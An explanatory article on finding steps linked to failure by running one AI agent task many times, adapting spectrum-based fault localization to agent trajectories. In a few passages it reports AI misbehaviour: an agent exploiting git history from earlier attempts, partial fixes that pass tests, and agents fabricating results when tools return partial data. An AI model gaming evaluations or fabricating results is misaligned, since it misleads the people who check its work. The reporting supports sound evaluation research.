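# Finding the steps linked to failure by running one AI agent task many times

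## Why one failed run is hard to explain, and what repeating it adds

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, opening a file or editing code, and reads each result before choosing the next action. A *run* is one complete attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the final result. Each *step* in a run is one action by the agent (a message, a tool call or an edit), together with the response it received if the log contains one. The run's *trajectory* is the ordered record of its steps, and its *outcome* is the pass or fail verdict.

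An agent rarely acts the same way twice on the same task, and it may pass once and fail once. Developers can use this variation by running one task many times, recording which steps appear in failed runs and which in successful ones, and ranking the steps by how closely they are associated with failure. This is one approach to *failure attribution*, which means identifying the agent or step responsible for a failed run. Most published studies concern systems in which several language-model agents work together, but the method doesn't require more than one agent.

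### A failed web search

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a run whose log is easy to misread. The system was Magentic-One, in which a lead agent plans the work and delegates it to specialists for web browsing, local files and code. Its task came from GAIA, a benchmark of real-world questions for AI assistants. It had to find the volume, in cubic metres, of the fish bag in the calculation in a University of Leicester paper, "Can Hiccup Supply Enough Fish to Maintain a Dragon's Diet?"

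At step 3, Magentic-One searched the web with an inaccurate description of what it was looking for. The search returned the wrong material, and later steps built on it. An attempt to read a file then produced a "file not found" error. Magentic-One can re-plan when it gets stuck, and at step 21 it searched again, but with another poor query, and the run failed.

Most people skimming the log would stop at that error. A language model that read the log to find the cause of the failure did too, blaming the file-reading step and passing over the search, which looked ordinary. The log is about 16,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write), and much of it is metadata and auxiliary output. A bigger problem than length is that every step of a failed run comes before the failure, including the harmless ones, so someone with only one run has nothing to compare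 a strange step against.

Experts also struggle to explain failed runs. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts identify the responsible agent and step in 184 failure logs, which took them 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours. They sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had visited to check whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. They were unsure of 15 to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

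### The decisive error

Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" needs a definition. A run can contain several mistakes, and not all of them lead to failure. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for the *decisive error*: the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. For a trajectory $\tau$, let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if the run fails and $Z(\tau) = 0$ if it succeeds. Take the action at step $t$, replace it with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged, and let the later actions follow from the correction. Call the resulting trajectory $\tau^{(t)}$. The decisive error is then at step

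$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}.$$

(The original notation also includes an index for the agent, which is unnecessary when there is only one.) In the fish-bag run, a good query at step 3 or step 21 might have rescued the task. If either would have been enough on its own, we select step 3 under the rule, since it is the earlier one.

The corrected run $\tau^{(t)}$ never happened. The log records only what followed the poor search, so an annotator has to imagine what would have followed a good one. The definition also assumes that the corrected run has a single outcome, but an agent that resumes from a corrected step may still fail for an unrelated reason. *DCFA* (2026), a more recent attribution method, uses a looser definition, in which the correction "could" reverse the failure. If an agent behaves differently from run to run, we can probably ask only that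 a correction make success much more likely.

### Why runs of the same task differ

A language model writes one token at a time, normally drawing each at random from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Once two runs differ by a single token, the model bases each later token on different text, so the difference tends to grow.

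Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how soon runs of the same task diverge. They collected 60,000 trajectories of coding agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, with ten runs per task for each configuration. With the model DeepSWE-preview at its usual temperature, the median pair of runs diverged at the fifth token. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most likely token and so repeat itself exactly, but the median pair still diverged at token 56.

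In one pair of temperature-0 runs, one run failed and the other succeeded. The task was to add an iteration method to a class in Django, a web framework, and both runs opened with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. In the failed run, the model continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class", looked inside a single file whose path it had assumed, and inserted the method where it broke Python's syntax. In the successful run, it wrote "Let me check the Django source code", searched a whole directory, and found the right place. The word "search" wasn't a mistake, and nobody reading the failed run alone would mark it as one.

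The leftover randomness at temperature 0 comes largely from the servers. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation to the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, which depends on who else is using the server at that moment. The common explanation, parallel hardware, is incomplete because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results to the last bit. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes routines that make the arithmetic independent of the batch, with an average slowdown of about 34%.

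Tools also add variation. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) notes that results on the live web shift with location, time of day and temporary server changes. Pages also sometimes load slowly or time out. A tightly controlled environment removes much of this variation. *ContractBench* (2026) uses a simulated clock, fixed random seeds and temperature 0, and 86.6% of its model-task pairs had the same outcome in all three runs. The remaining variation was concentrated in a few timing-sensitive tasks.

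Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, isolated the variation that comes from the model by using simulated tools that always gave the same answer to the same call. Six models attempted each of 19 tasks ten times at temperature 1. Across repeated runs, they mostly called the same tools in the same order (an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the arguments they gave those tools, such as the wording of a search query, were less consistent (0.69). Their final texts matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Failures were more common where the sequence of tools varied more, but variation in the arguments had no significant relation to correctness.

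That average comes from fairly simple tasks, though, and in the fish-bag run the wording of a query was what went wrong. Other differences in detail can matter too. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) studied clinical agents, and one model under random sampling placed orders in 43 groups of identical runs. In 28 of those groups some value differed between the runs, and in three of them the dose differed. Two runs of one task will differ in many places, and most of these differences are probably harmless, but there seems to be no safe way to tell in advance which kinds matter.

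### What repetition adds

Ge and colleagues ran the fish-bag task four more times. Two runs failed and two succeeded, so the set had *mixed outcomes*, meaning at least one success and at least one failure. The failed runs repeated the poor search, while the successful runs used a different, more effective one. The agent that reads local files did not act in any of the four runs, so the task can fail without that agent's error message. Planning steps appeared in both failed and successful runs.

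The simplest form of the method compares how often each step appears in failed and successful runs. A step that is frequent in failures and rare in successes may have contributed to the failures. A step that is equally frequent in both is probably incidental, because even if it does some damage, its presence cannot explain why some runs passed and others failed.

The file-reading step is slightly harder to judge. It never occurred in a successful run either, but it was absent from two of the three failures, which makes it less suspicious. A useful *suspiciousness score*, the number the method uses to rank steps, has to account for both facts. One appearance in five runs is weak evidence either way.

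At least for coding agents, the same task produces both successes and failures often enough to make this practical. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' configurations of DeepSWE-preview, an estimated 52.9% of tasks had at least one success in five attempts, and 15.5% had five successes. The difference, 37.4%, is the share of tasks with at least one success and one failure. For Devstral-2, a stronger model, the estimated share is 27.1%.

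### Origins in software debugging

Programmers ranked possible causes of failure this way long before language models. In *spectrum-based fault localization*, a developer runs a program's tests, records which lines each test executes, and scores every line from four counts: the failing tests that executed it, the failing tests that did not, and the same two counts for passing tests. Tarantula and Ochiai are two well-known formulas for the score. The developer starts by reading the lines most closely associated with failure.

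*Spectrum-Based Fault Localisation for Multi-Agent Systems* (Passos, Abreu and Rossetti, 2015) extended the technique to software agents. The agents were simulated gold miners that followed hand-written rules, and the technique ranked whole agents rather than their steps. Because the miners made their own choices, the researchers ran each test case 75 times to cover as many of those choices as possible.

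Ordinary fault localization does not need such repetition, since its variation comes from tests with different inputs. The closer precedent is research on *flaky tests*, software tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail although nobody has changed the code. In *Root Causing Flaky Tests in a Large-Scale Industrial Setting* (2019), Lam, Godefroid and colleagues ran 315 flaky Microsoft tests 100 times each and compared the logs of passing and failing runs. Their tool, RootFinder, evaluates true-or-false statements about the program's behaviour, such as whether a function returned the same value as on the previous call. If a statement is true in some passing runs and false in others, it is probably irrelevant, because the test passed either way. A statement that varies among failing runs is probably irrelevant for the same reason, and so is one that has the same value in every run. The statements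 worth investigating have one value in all passing runs and the opposite value in all failing runs.

One of the Microsoft tests required two objects to have different random identification numbers. The random number generator took its starting value from the system clock, so two calls in quick succession could produce the same number and make the test fail. RootFinder ranked the right statement first out of 408. It did much worse on a failure that depended on the precise timing of two parallel threads, where it ranked the useful statement 3,231st out of 127,187. For most of the tests, there were no passing and failing runs to compare, because only 44 of the 315 both passed and failed within their 100 runs.

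In *De-Flake Your Tests* (2020), Ziftci and Cavalcanti describe a tool they developed at Google that runs a flaky test 50 times. For each failing run, it finds the passing run that stays identical to it the longest from the start, then shows the developer the first lines where the two differ. Two developers from outside the teams concerned judged the tool's reports on 83 issues that other engineers had already fixed. For 68 issues (about 82%), the report led at least one of them to predict the actual fix.

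### Steps in place of lines of code

Google's shortcut does not work well for language-model agents. The first difference between two executions of a program is informative because they can share a long stretch of identical behaviour, but two agent runs diverge almost immediately, often over a trivial choice of words, so their first difference does little to explain the failure. Microsoft's all-or-nothing rule is also awkward, because an agent can fail the same task in several ways and no single step has to occur in every failure. A graded score is better suited to such varied failures.

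The larger change is that an agent has no fixed lines of code to count. Line 12 of a program is the same in every test, but an agent's steps are new text each time. When the poor search recurred in the fish-bag re-runs, its punctuation and word order could differ slightly, and a literal comparison would treat each version as a separate step that occurred once. As Schouwenaars (2026) explains in *Can Timing Localize Agent Failures?*, a person or program has to group steps by common traits before counting them. Tidy logs do not remove the problem, because records with the same structure can differ in meaning, as Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*. Grouping too broadly is just as damaging as not grouping at all. If the poor query and the good one both count as "web search", that step appears in all five fish-bag runs, and the counts no longer show the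 difference between failure and success.

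## Collecting runs that can be compared

Before counting steps, a developer needs a set of runs that differ only because the agent acted differently. If the successful runs used a newer model or had more memory, the steps that distinguish them from the failed runs may only reflect that advantage.

Every run should use the same task and wording, model version, standing instructions for the agent, tools and starting state of the environment. The sampling settings (such as temperature), the time and memory limits, and the grading program should also stay the same. Only the random choice of tokens and the resulting differences in behaviour may vary.

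A task can change even if nobody edits it. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, and found 28 that needed repair. Twelve of those had drifted since release because they relied on software packages, online services or web pages that had changed. Ten runs from spring and ten from autumn may therefore be runs of two different tasks. The usual repair is to remove the outside dependency or, if that isn't possible, to lock it to one version.

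### Why the task must stay the same

Pooling runs from many tasks gives more data but can reverse the result. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 trajectories from 19 coding agents, nearly all of which had attempted each of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified once. They first compared each agent's failed and successful runs across all tasks. For every agent, the failed runs were longer, by 14.0% to 111.9%.

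They then compared runs within each task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. This time the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. Successful runs were longer on 263 of these tasks (63%).

Pooling runs from different tasks can mislead because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent always takes 20 steps on an easy task and 60 on a hard one, and passes nine of ten easy runs but only one of ten hard runs. Within each task, length is unrelated to success. Yet across all 20 runs, the failures average 56 steps and the successes 24, because most failures come from the hard task. Difficulty is a *confounder* here because it makes both long runs and failure more likely. It can distort the score of any step in the same way. If an agent re-reads files more often on hard tasks, re-reading will correlate with failure in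 the pooled data even if it helps.

Mehtiyev and Assunção's within-task comparison also has a weakness, because it compares different agents. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the successes on a task come disproportionately from the stronger agents, which work differently. In a sample of six agents, the strong ones spent 35 to 37% of their steps checking their work, however large the required fix was, while the weak ones spent 12 to 19%. Successful runs may therefore be longer partly because stronger agents produced more of them. Neither comparison shows whether a given agent does better on a given task when it takes more steps. Testing that requires running the same agent on the same task repeatedly.

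### Keeping runs separate

The method treats each run as a separate piece of evidence, so one run must not affect another. An agent that keeps notes between sessions may use what it learned in one run during the next. Data left in the environment by earlier runs can have the same effect. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes internal tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the record of past code changes) from earlier attempts.

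Shared state can also cause failures. If a full disk makes eight runs fail, they are counted as eight separate failures even though they had one cause, and anything the agent happened to do in those runs looks more suspicious than it should.

Resetting the task's files between runs may not be enough to keep one run from affecting the next. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, replayed fixed tool calls without a language model, so only the handling of the environment could change the result. Run A triggered a write to a service that happened either immediately or after a delay of 25 to 250 milliseconds. Run B then started with fresh task files but used the same service. It passed if the service still held B's starting value at scoring time. A's write changed B's result in all 150 pairs with a delay and in none of the 50 without one.

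The effect disappeared when each run had its own storage within the service. It also disappeared when the researchers waited for A's write to finish, restored the service and checked that the restoration had worked. They chose the delays to produce the problem, so the 150 pairs show how it happens but can't be used to estimate how common it is. The researchers also reviewed ten public test protocols. Eight clearly documented how to reset state or deliberately keep it, but only three gave clear evidence that runs could count as separate.

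Each run should start in a new copy of the environment, with the agent's memory cleared. *AlphaDiana* (2026) lists several ways to reset, including restoring a snapshot of the file system, clearing temporary folders and restarting services. Some agents are meant to remember earlier work. *No Reset* (2026) tests such agents on sequences of tasks, starts each sequence from a clean state, and treats the whole sequence as one unit in its statistics. A developer looking for faulty steps could do the same, but would have far fewer units to compare.

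### Getting both outcomes

A set of runs is useful only if it has mixed outcomes. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability $p$ in each of $k$ independent runs. All of them succeed with probability $p^k$, and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of getting at least one of each is what remains:

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^k - (1-p)^k.$$

| Success rate $p$ | 3 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs | 50 runs |
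|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 20% | 48% | 89% | 99% | over 99% |
| 50% | 75% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The formula is symmetric, so an agent that succeeds 95% of the time is as hard to study as one that succeeds 5% of the time. Shared state usually lowers the chance of getting both successes and failures, because it makes runs succeed or fail together. Both outcomes are necessary but may not be enough, since one success and 19 failures can rarely distinguish a real association from coincidence.

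Real tasks produce mixed outcomes less often than an average success rate would suggest. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents use everyday and professional software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. The data include 2,286 pairs of one model and one task with three runs each. Of these pairs, 12.5% always succeeded, 65.0% always failed and 22.5% were mixed. (Lee also argues that drifting away from the usual set of tools caused many of the failures in the mixed pairs, which is a stronger claim than these counts can support.)

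About 24% of those runs succeeded. If every pair had a 24% success rate, the formula would predict mixed outcomes in 54% of them. The actual share is less than half of that because most pairs have a success rate close to 0 or 1. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) found a similar split with more runs per task. Of 150 tasks run eight times each, 77 always succeeded, 28 never did, and the other 45 (30%) had mixed outcomes. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built on scientific software, 28.0% of model-task pairs had mixed outcomes after three valid attempts.

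It therefore makes sense to run many candidate tasks a few times, then use the remaining budget to rerun those that both passed and failed. Schouwenaars ran three SWE-Bench Verified tasks 165, 81 and 96 times, with pass rates of 33.3%, 70.4% and 49.0%. Existing collections of agent logs were unsuitable because some held only failures and another had too few runs of each system on each task.

### When the agent always fails

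If an agent never succeeds, the task is the first thing to check. According to Anthropic, when a frontier model fails 100 times out of 100, the task is most often broken. A simple test is to submit a known correct solution and see whether the grader accepts it. A task can pass this test even though every agent fails it. *ProbeAgent* (2026) audited nine test environments that all of its agents had failed, and the reference solution passed in each one.

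An agent may also fail in every run because it repeats the same mistake. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, even though each needed at most ten changes to a single file. The best agents found the right file in all 12, but in ten they misjudged what kind of change was needed or how far it should reach. One bug in matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, could double a figure's resolution each time someone saved and reloaded it. The agent tried to change how screens display figures, but the correct fix was three lines in the code that saves them. If a mistake like this occurs in every run, comparing runs cannot expose it, however many there are.

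More runs will help if success is rare but possible, and they leave the original question unchanged, but many may be needed. At a success rate of 1%, it takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Recorded successes are also less reliable when success is rare. If the true success rate is 1% and the grader wrongly accepts 1% of bad results, about half of the recorded successes are false.

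Using an easier version of the task takes less compute, but the ranking then applies to failures on the easier version. A hint that names the faulty file, for example, removes the search steps that may have caused the original failures. Extending the time limit changes the task less. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of all failed attempts on the repaired Terminal-Bench had run out of time, and they tried limits up to 32 times longer. This nearly eliminated timeouts for most agents, and the tasks that remained unsolved were probably too hard for the agents in that set-up. Runs of the easier and original versions should stay in separate sets, since pooling them would again mix runs of different difficulty. Using successful runs from a stronger model would reintroduce differences between agents.

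Partial credit keeps the task the same but scores each run on whether it reaches a milestone instead of whether it passes. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but does not process the refund. If some runs reach verification and others don't, the developer can look for steps associated with missing that milestone. This could help the developer remove an early obstacle, but if no run completes the refund, the developer can't use the ranking to find out why.

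### When the outcome label is wrong

A wrong pass or fail verdict puts a run in the wrong group for comparison. Random errors mostly make a harmful step look less harmful than it is. Errors that depend on what the agent did are worse, because they can move a harmless step to the top of the ranking.

Overly strict graders produce errors of this kind. In one Terminal-Bench task, *query-optimize*, the grader required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, a condition missing from the instructions. An agent that changed the file would fail however good its query was, and the ranking would link failure to a step that the instructions allowed. After Buchanan and colleagues repaired tasks, mainly by fixing their graders, pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to over 50%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks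 in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, are broken. Some of their tests require details that were not in the prompt, and others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass.

Scoring a run too early or too late can also produce the wrong verdict. In another part of their replay experiment, Casheekar and Tangirala scored delayed writes as soon as the agent stopped and recorded 50 successes in 200 runs. When they waited for the writes to finish, all 200 succeeded. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose grader replays the reference solution in the task's database and never restores the state the agent left. The first verdict is unaffected, but software that scores the run again will read the reference solution's result instead of the agent's.

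#### Lucky successes

A run can also pass without being a good example of success. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 SWE-Bench Verified tasks. For each run, they merged other passing runs of the same task into a map of approaches that had worked. They then scored how much of the map the run covered and how orderly its progress was from exploring to editing to checking. By this measure, 122 runs (10.7%) were "Lucky Passes". The share varied by model, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

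That figure is not an error rate for the labels. In 41 of the 122 runs, the agent made only a partial fix that still passed the tests, so the "pass" label is arguably wrong. In another 42, the agent reached a working fix by brute force. Those labels are correct, but the runs contain many bad steps, which the method will count as steps found in successful runs. Another 15 took an unusual but valid route.

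Reading passing runs for incomplete fixes is worthwhile, and a developer can relabel the runs that have them as failures. Removing all successful runs that are messy is riskier. If a developer drops successful runs because they contain blind retries, blind retries will become associated with failure even if they are harmless.

#### Failures of infrastructure

Some runs fail because of the infrastructure around the agent. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a test of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. When the system stopped any run that exceeded the recommended resources, infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts. The rate fell to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and to 0.5% with no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting.

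These errors can look like the agent's own behaviour in the log. *MANGO Arena* (2026) puts language models in charge of companies in a simulated supply chain. In its first round, 22 of 288 calls to a DeepSeek model failed, and so did 8 calls to a second model, Luna. The simulation recorded each failed call as an order for zero goods and a breach of the rules, although the model had made no decision. Luna's calls failed because the account had exceeded its limit of 20 requests a minute, and the failures stopped once the software kept to that limit.

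Researchers commonly discard runs that end abnormally or never finish. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) planned 5,040 runs and excluded 1,197 of these, mainly because of problems with infrastructure and test software. Schouwenaars also discarded runs with failed model calls or tool timeouts. This is reasonable when the agent's actions played no part in the problem, but often they did. In a Terminal-Bench task about fitting a statistical model, some agents begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the installation crashes the run before the agent has written any of the solution. An agent that uses only Python's standard library can avoid the problem. If the limit is part of the task, installing the packages is a mistake, and discarding the crashed runs would remove the evidence of it.

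*InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer infrastructure, repeats a run without scoring it if something breaks while the system is preparing the environment or starting the agent. Once the agent can act, every run counts, including timeouts and runs in which the agent damages its own environment. If the damage stops the grader from running, the run scores zero, so an agent can't get another try by breaking its environment. A developer ranking steps could adopt the same rule, with an exception for outages that clearly began outside the agent's environment, and should decide on the rule and its exception before looking at the ranking.

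## Deciding when steps in different runs count as the same step

A developer first decides which steps in different runs count as the same step and gives them a shared label, called a *step type*. For each step type, the developer then needs the same *four counts* that fault localization uses for a line of code, with runs in place of tests. A poor grouping can hide the step responsible for the failures or make a harmless one look suspicious.

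### Why position and exact wording fail

The simplest rule matches steps by position, comparing the fifth step of one run with the fifth step of another. This stops working once one run includes an extra step. If an agent opens an extra file at step 2, all its later steps shift back by one place, and the rule compares edits with tests. Yagubyan's measure of how consistently agents fill in tool arguments has this weakness because it pairs tool calls by position. If two runs send an identical email but only one looks up a contact first, the measure doesn't count the emails as a match.

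In Yagubyan's runs with simulated tools, 60% of first divergences came within the first two steps. But the tasks were short, averaging 1.9 tool calls for the easy ones and 3.0 for the hard ones, so the runs had little room to diverge later.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) found that how often runs diverge early varies widely between models. Four models each answered 200 questions from HotpotQA ten times at temperature 0.7. The benchmark's questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the agent had three tools, which let it search for document titles, retrieve a document and submit an answer. With Llama 3.1 70B, the runs had diverged by step 2 on 50.5% of the questions, compared with only 4 to 6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

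These rates depend on what counts as the same action. Mehta also compared runs in pairs on 100 of the questions, and two Llama runs took the same action at step 1 only 38% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with half of the questions showing no divergence by step 2, unless the two measures are based on different definitions of an action. Perhaps one compares only the tool's name and the other also compares the query.

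Some steps in one run have no counterpart in another. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, ran 739 questions ten times each through a deployed system that searches product documentation. A language model judged the two answers to be different in 8,092 pairs of runs, about 24% of all pairs. In a fifth of those, the first difference was the number of searches the system launched in parallel in its first round. If one run launches four searches and another launches three, one search has no match.

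Matching steps by exact wording works no better. Bjarnason and colleagues' coding runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and after that few steps are likely to match word for word. Differently worded steps can still mean the same thing. In Gupta and colleagues' data, repeated answers to a question averaged 0.90 on BERTScore, which compares meaning, but only 0.49 on BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases. Those figures are for final answers, and the two scales aren't directly comparable, but search queries probably vary similarly.

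A looser rule treats two steps as the same if their texts are similar enough. Gupta and colleagues compared queries by the words they shared and applied a fixed threshold. They did not test other thresholds, and they warn that their results may depend on the ones they chose. Shared words are also a crude guide to meaning, since "delete the file" and "do not delete the file" share most of their words, while "price" and "cost" share none. The developer also needs a rule for forming groups from similar pairs, because step A may be similar enough to B, and B to C, without A being similar enough to C.

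### How much detail a label should keep

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug in how a program reads dates. Three runs fail and three succeed, and in each run the agent tests its change once before submitting it. In the failed runs, it runs only the test for the reported bug, typing a slightly different command each time. In two of the successful runs, it runs the project's whole test suite. In the third, it runs only the one test, again with a new command. The four counts depend on how much detail the label keeps:

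| Level of detail | Step type | Failed runs with it | Failed runs without it | Successful runs with it | Successful runs without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact command | `pytest tests/test_dates.py -k iso` | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Scope of the test | Ran only the test for the reported bug | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Kind of action | Ran tests | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

With exact commands as labels, nearly every step is unique. The command in the table occurs in one failed run and no successful one, but so does almost every other step in that run, even trivial ones. These steps all get the same four counts, so no score can separate them. With the broadest label, every run contains the step, so its presence doesn't distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Only the middle label shows that narrow testing was more common in the failed runs.

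The best level for grouping steps depends on the fault. If the runs had failed because the agent edited its code again after testing it, the middle label would miss the problem because it records how much the agent tested, not when. A developer can count steps at several levels, but each additional level increases the chance of finding a pattern by coincidence.

A rough check is to count how many runs contain each step type before looking at the outcomes. If most types occur in a single run, the labels are too fine, and if most occur in nearly every run, they are too coarse. Duminică (2026), in *Interaction Pattern-Based Fault Localization in Multi-Agent Systems*, automates part of this check with a filter that drops any pattern found in fewer than five runs, in fewer than three failed runs, or in more than 75% of all runs.

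The upper limit can remove patterns linked to failure when most runs fail. For AG2, one of the four multi-agent systems in that study, 497 of 597 runs failed. A pattern found in every failed run and in no successful one would appear in 83% of the runs, so the filter would discard it.

### Ways of defining step types

#### Tools and roles

The least detailed definition counts two steps as the same if they call the same tool. Most agent logs already list each run's tool calls. The developer reduces each run to the set of tools it used, ignoring order, repetition and arguments, and gets a table of which runs used which tools. The labels are exact because no language model has to interpret the steps.

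Yagubyan found a link between failure and varying tool sequences, which are closely related to tool sets. The link results partly from the grading rule, which required certain tools for each task and marked any run that skipped one as incorrect.

Tool sets are useful for recording omissions. An agent may fail because it never ran the tests, but a ranking of the steps it took would leave this out. The developer can add "never used the test tool" as its own step type.

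Tool names are often too coarse to distinguish steps. In Mehta's second experiment, on coding tasks, the models did everything through a command line, so every run would have the same set of tool names, with only one item in it.

In a system with several agents, the label can be the role of the agent that acted. Nguyen (2026), in *Spectrum-based Fault Localization for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, tried this with HyperAgent, a coding system in which a planner directs other agents that find, edit and run code, each with its own helpers. The study used logs from 20 runs of each of five SWE-Bench Verified tasks. Such systems use nearly every role in nearly every run, so recording only which roles were present produces ties between roles.

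Nguyen therefore gave each role a weight in each run. The weight depended on how many messages the role sent, either in the whole run or in its final part, or on how many of its messages resembled the final code. For $k$ messages, the weight is

$$M(k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha k}} \text{ if } k > 0, \qquad M(0) = 0,$$

where $\alpha$ controls how quickly the weight rises towards 1. The output is a weighted version of the four counts. The sum of $M(k)$ over the failed runs replaces the number of failed runs with the role, and the sum of $1 - M(k)$ replaces the number without it. Successful runs work the same way.

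This formula removes most of the information that the message counts were supposed to add. In Nguyen's worked example, a helper that searches the code sent an average of 13.0 messages in the 11 failed runs and 6.6 in the nine successful ones, yet its average weights were nearly the same, at 0.993 and 0.984. Those weights fit $\alpha = 1$. At the stated default of $\alpha = 10$, a single message already has a weight of 0.99995, so the weights again show little more than whether a helper sent any messages.

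Counting only messages that resemble the final code gave better rankings in Nguyen's tests. But it may miss early mistakes, because a decision to search the wrong folder can look little like the code the agent eventually writes. A single agent has only one role, so a developer would need a substitute for role, such as the phase of work (searching, editing or testing).

#### Timing and order

Schouwenaars also uses HyperAgent logs and labels each step with a role, an action and a time window. A language model sorts the messages between agents into categories such as instruction, reasoning, exploration, code and report, while tool calls keep the tool's name. The procedure then divides each run into time windows, so one step type might be "planner, instruction, last third of the run". The output is a table of how often each combination occurs in failed and successful runs.

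A run can be divided into a fixed number of equal windows, windows with a fixed number of steps, overlapping windows, or windows that end wherever one agent hands over to another.

Timing helps if a fault is tied to a particular point in a run. The planner's faulty instructions mostly came at the very start, when it made a poor plan, or at the very end, when it declared the task finished too early. Eight of the 14 faulty edits came in the first 30% of a run, but the agent made edits throughout, so no time window separated the faulty ones from the rest.

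The main weakness is sparse data. The 96 runs of one task contained 59 combinations of role and action, five of which occurred only once. The most accurate version used 39 windows, which allows up to 2,301 step types. Schouwenaars also counts occurrences instead of runs, so one run that repeats an action many times can outweigh several others.

Windows that scale with run length cause another problem. Step 10 is in the middle third of a 20-step run but in the first third of a 60-step run. If failed runs tend to be longer, the same early action can get different labels in failed and successful runs.

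Duminică's step types keep the order of steps but not their timing. Fixed rules convert each log into a sequence of labels drawn from a set of eight: request, plan, act, inform, passed check, failed check, error and terminate. The procedure then treats every sequence of two to five consecutive labels as a step type and records which runs contain it. Longer sequences give more detailed step types, since eight labels allow 64 different pairs but 4,096 different sequences of four.

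The rules take little compute and always give the same log the same labels. But they discard the content of each step, so a good edit and a bad one both get the label "act". Overlapping sequences also fill the ranking with near-duplicates. In 186 runs of one coding task, the second-ranked pattern was "act, failed check, act, failed check", and the third was the same loop starting one step later.

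#### Meaning

Ge and colleagues keep the most detail. Their method splits each raw log into chunks, and a language model turns each chunk into triples of agent, action and resulting state. For example, a triple might be the web agent, a search and the page it returned. The method pools the triples from all runs, sorts them by agent and uses the model to group those with the same meaning. One representative triple then replaces each group. The output is a table showing which runs contain each representative triple, and how often.

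This can merge two wordings of the same poor search while keeping a better search separate, as the fish-bag example required. It also works for a single agent, since sorting by agent then has no effect. The method takes 105 minutes per failure on average, nearly all of it spent collecting and labelling the runs. Scoring usually takes less than a minute.

The groups also depend on a model's judgement. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) measured agreement between two language models using kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.58 when the models labelled agent behaviour, but 0.91 when they only had to compare an answer with the known correct one. It therefore makes sense to use fixed rules for whatever they can capture, such as the tool name or the file an agent edited, and to use a model only for distinctions of meaning.

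### When the label contains the result

Ge and colleagues include the resulting state because they define the decisive error by the bad state it leads to. However, a step type such as "search that returned wrong results" will probably be much more common in failed runs partly because "wrong results" already describes some of the failure. At the extreme, "submitted an incorrect answer" would occur in every failed run and no successful one, so it would top the ranking but give the developer no new information.

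The "failed check" label has a milder form of this problem. In Duminică's 186 runs of one task, the top-ranked pattern was "request, plan, act, failed check". Both failed and successful runs reached the right function, but the failed runs changed it incorrectly. A failed check shows that the code was already wrong, so the pattern is better for identifying which runs will fail than for finding the mistake in them.

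One solution is to label actions and responses separately and rank only the actions. For the fish-bag search, a label such as "query without the paper's title" would depend only on what the agent wrote. The developer could then read the responses to see how a highly ranked query might have led to failure.

Ignoring tool responses completely would hide failures that start in the tools. Two runs may send the same request and get different replies, so their actions alone would not explain why one failed. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* introduced faults into an agent's tools. Agents confidently made up results in up to 38% of cases when a tool returned partial data. They more often reported the failure when the tool firmly refused the request.

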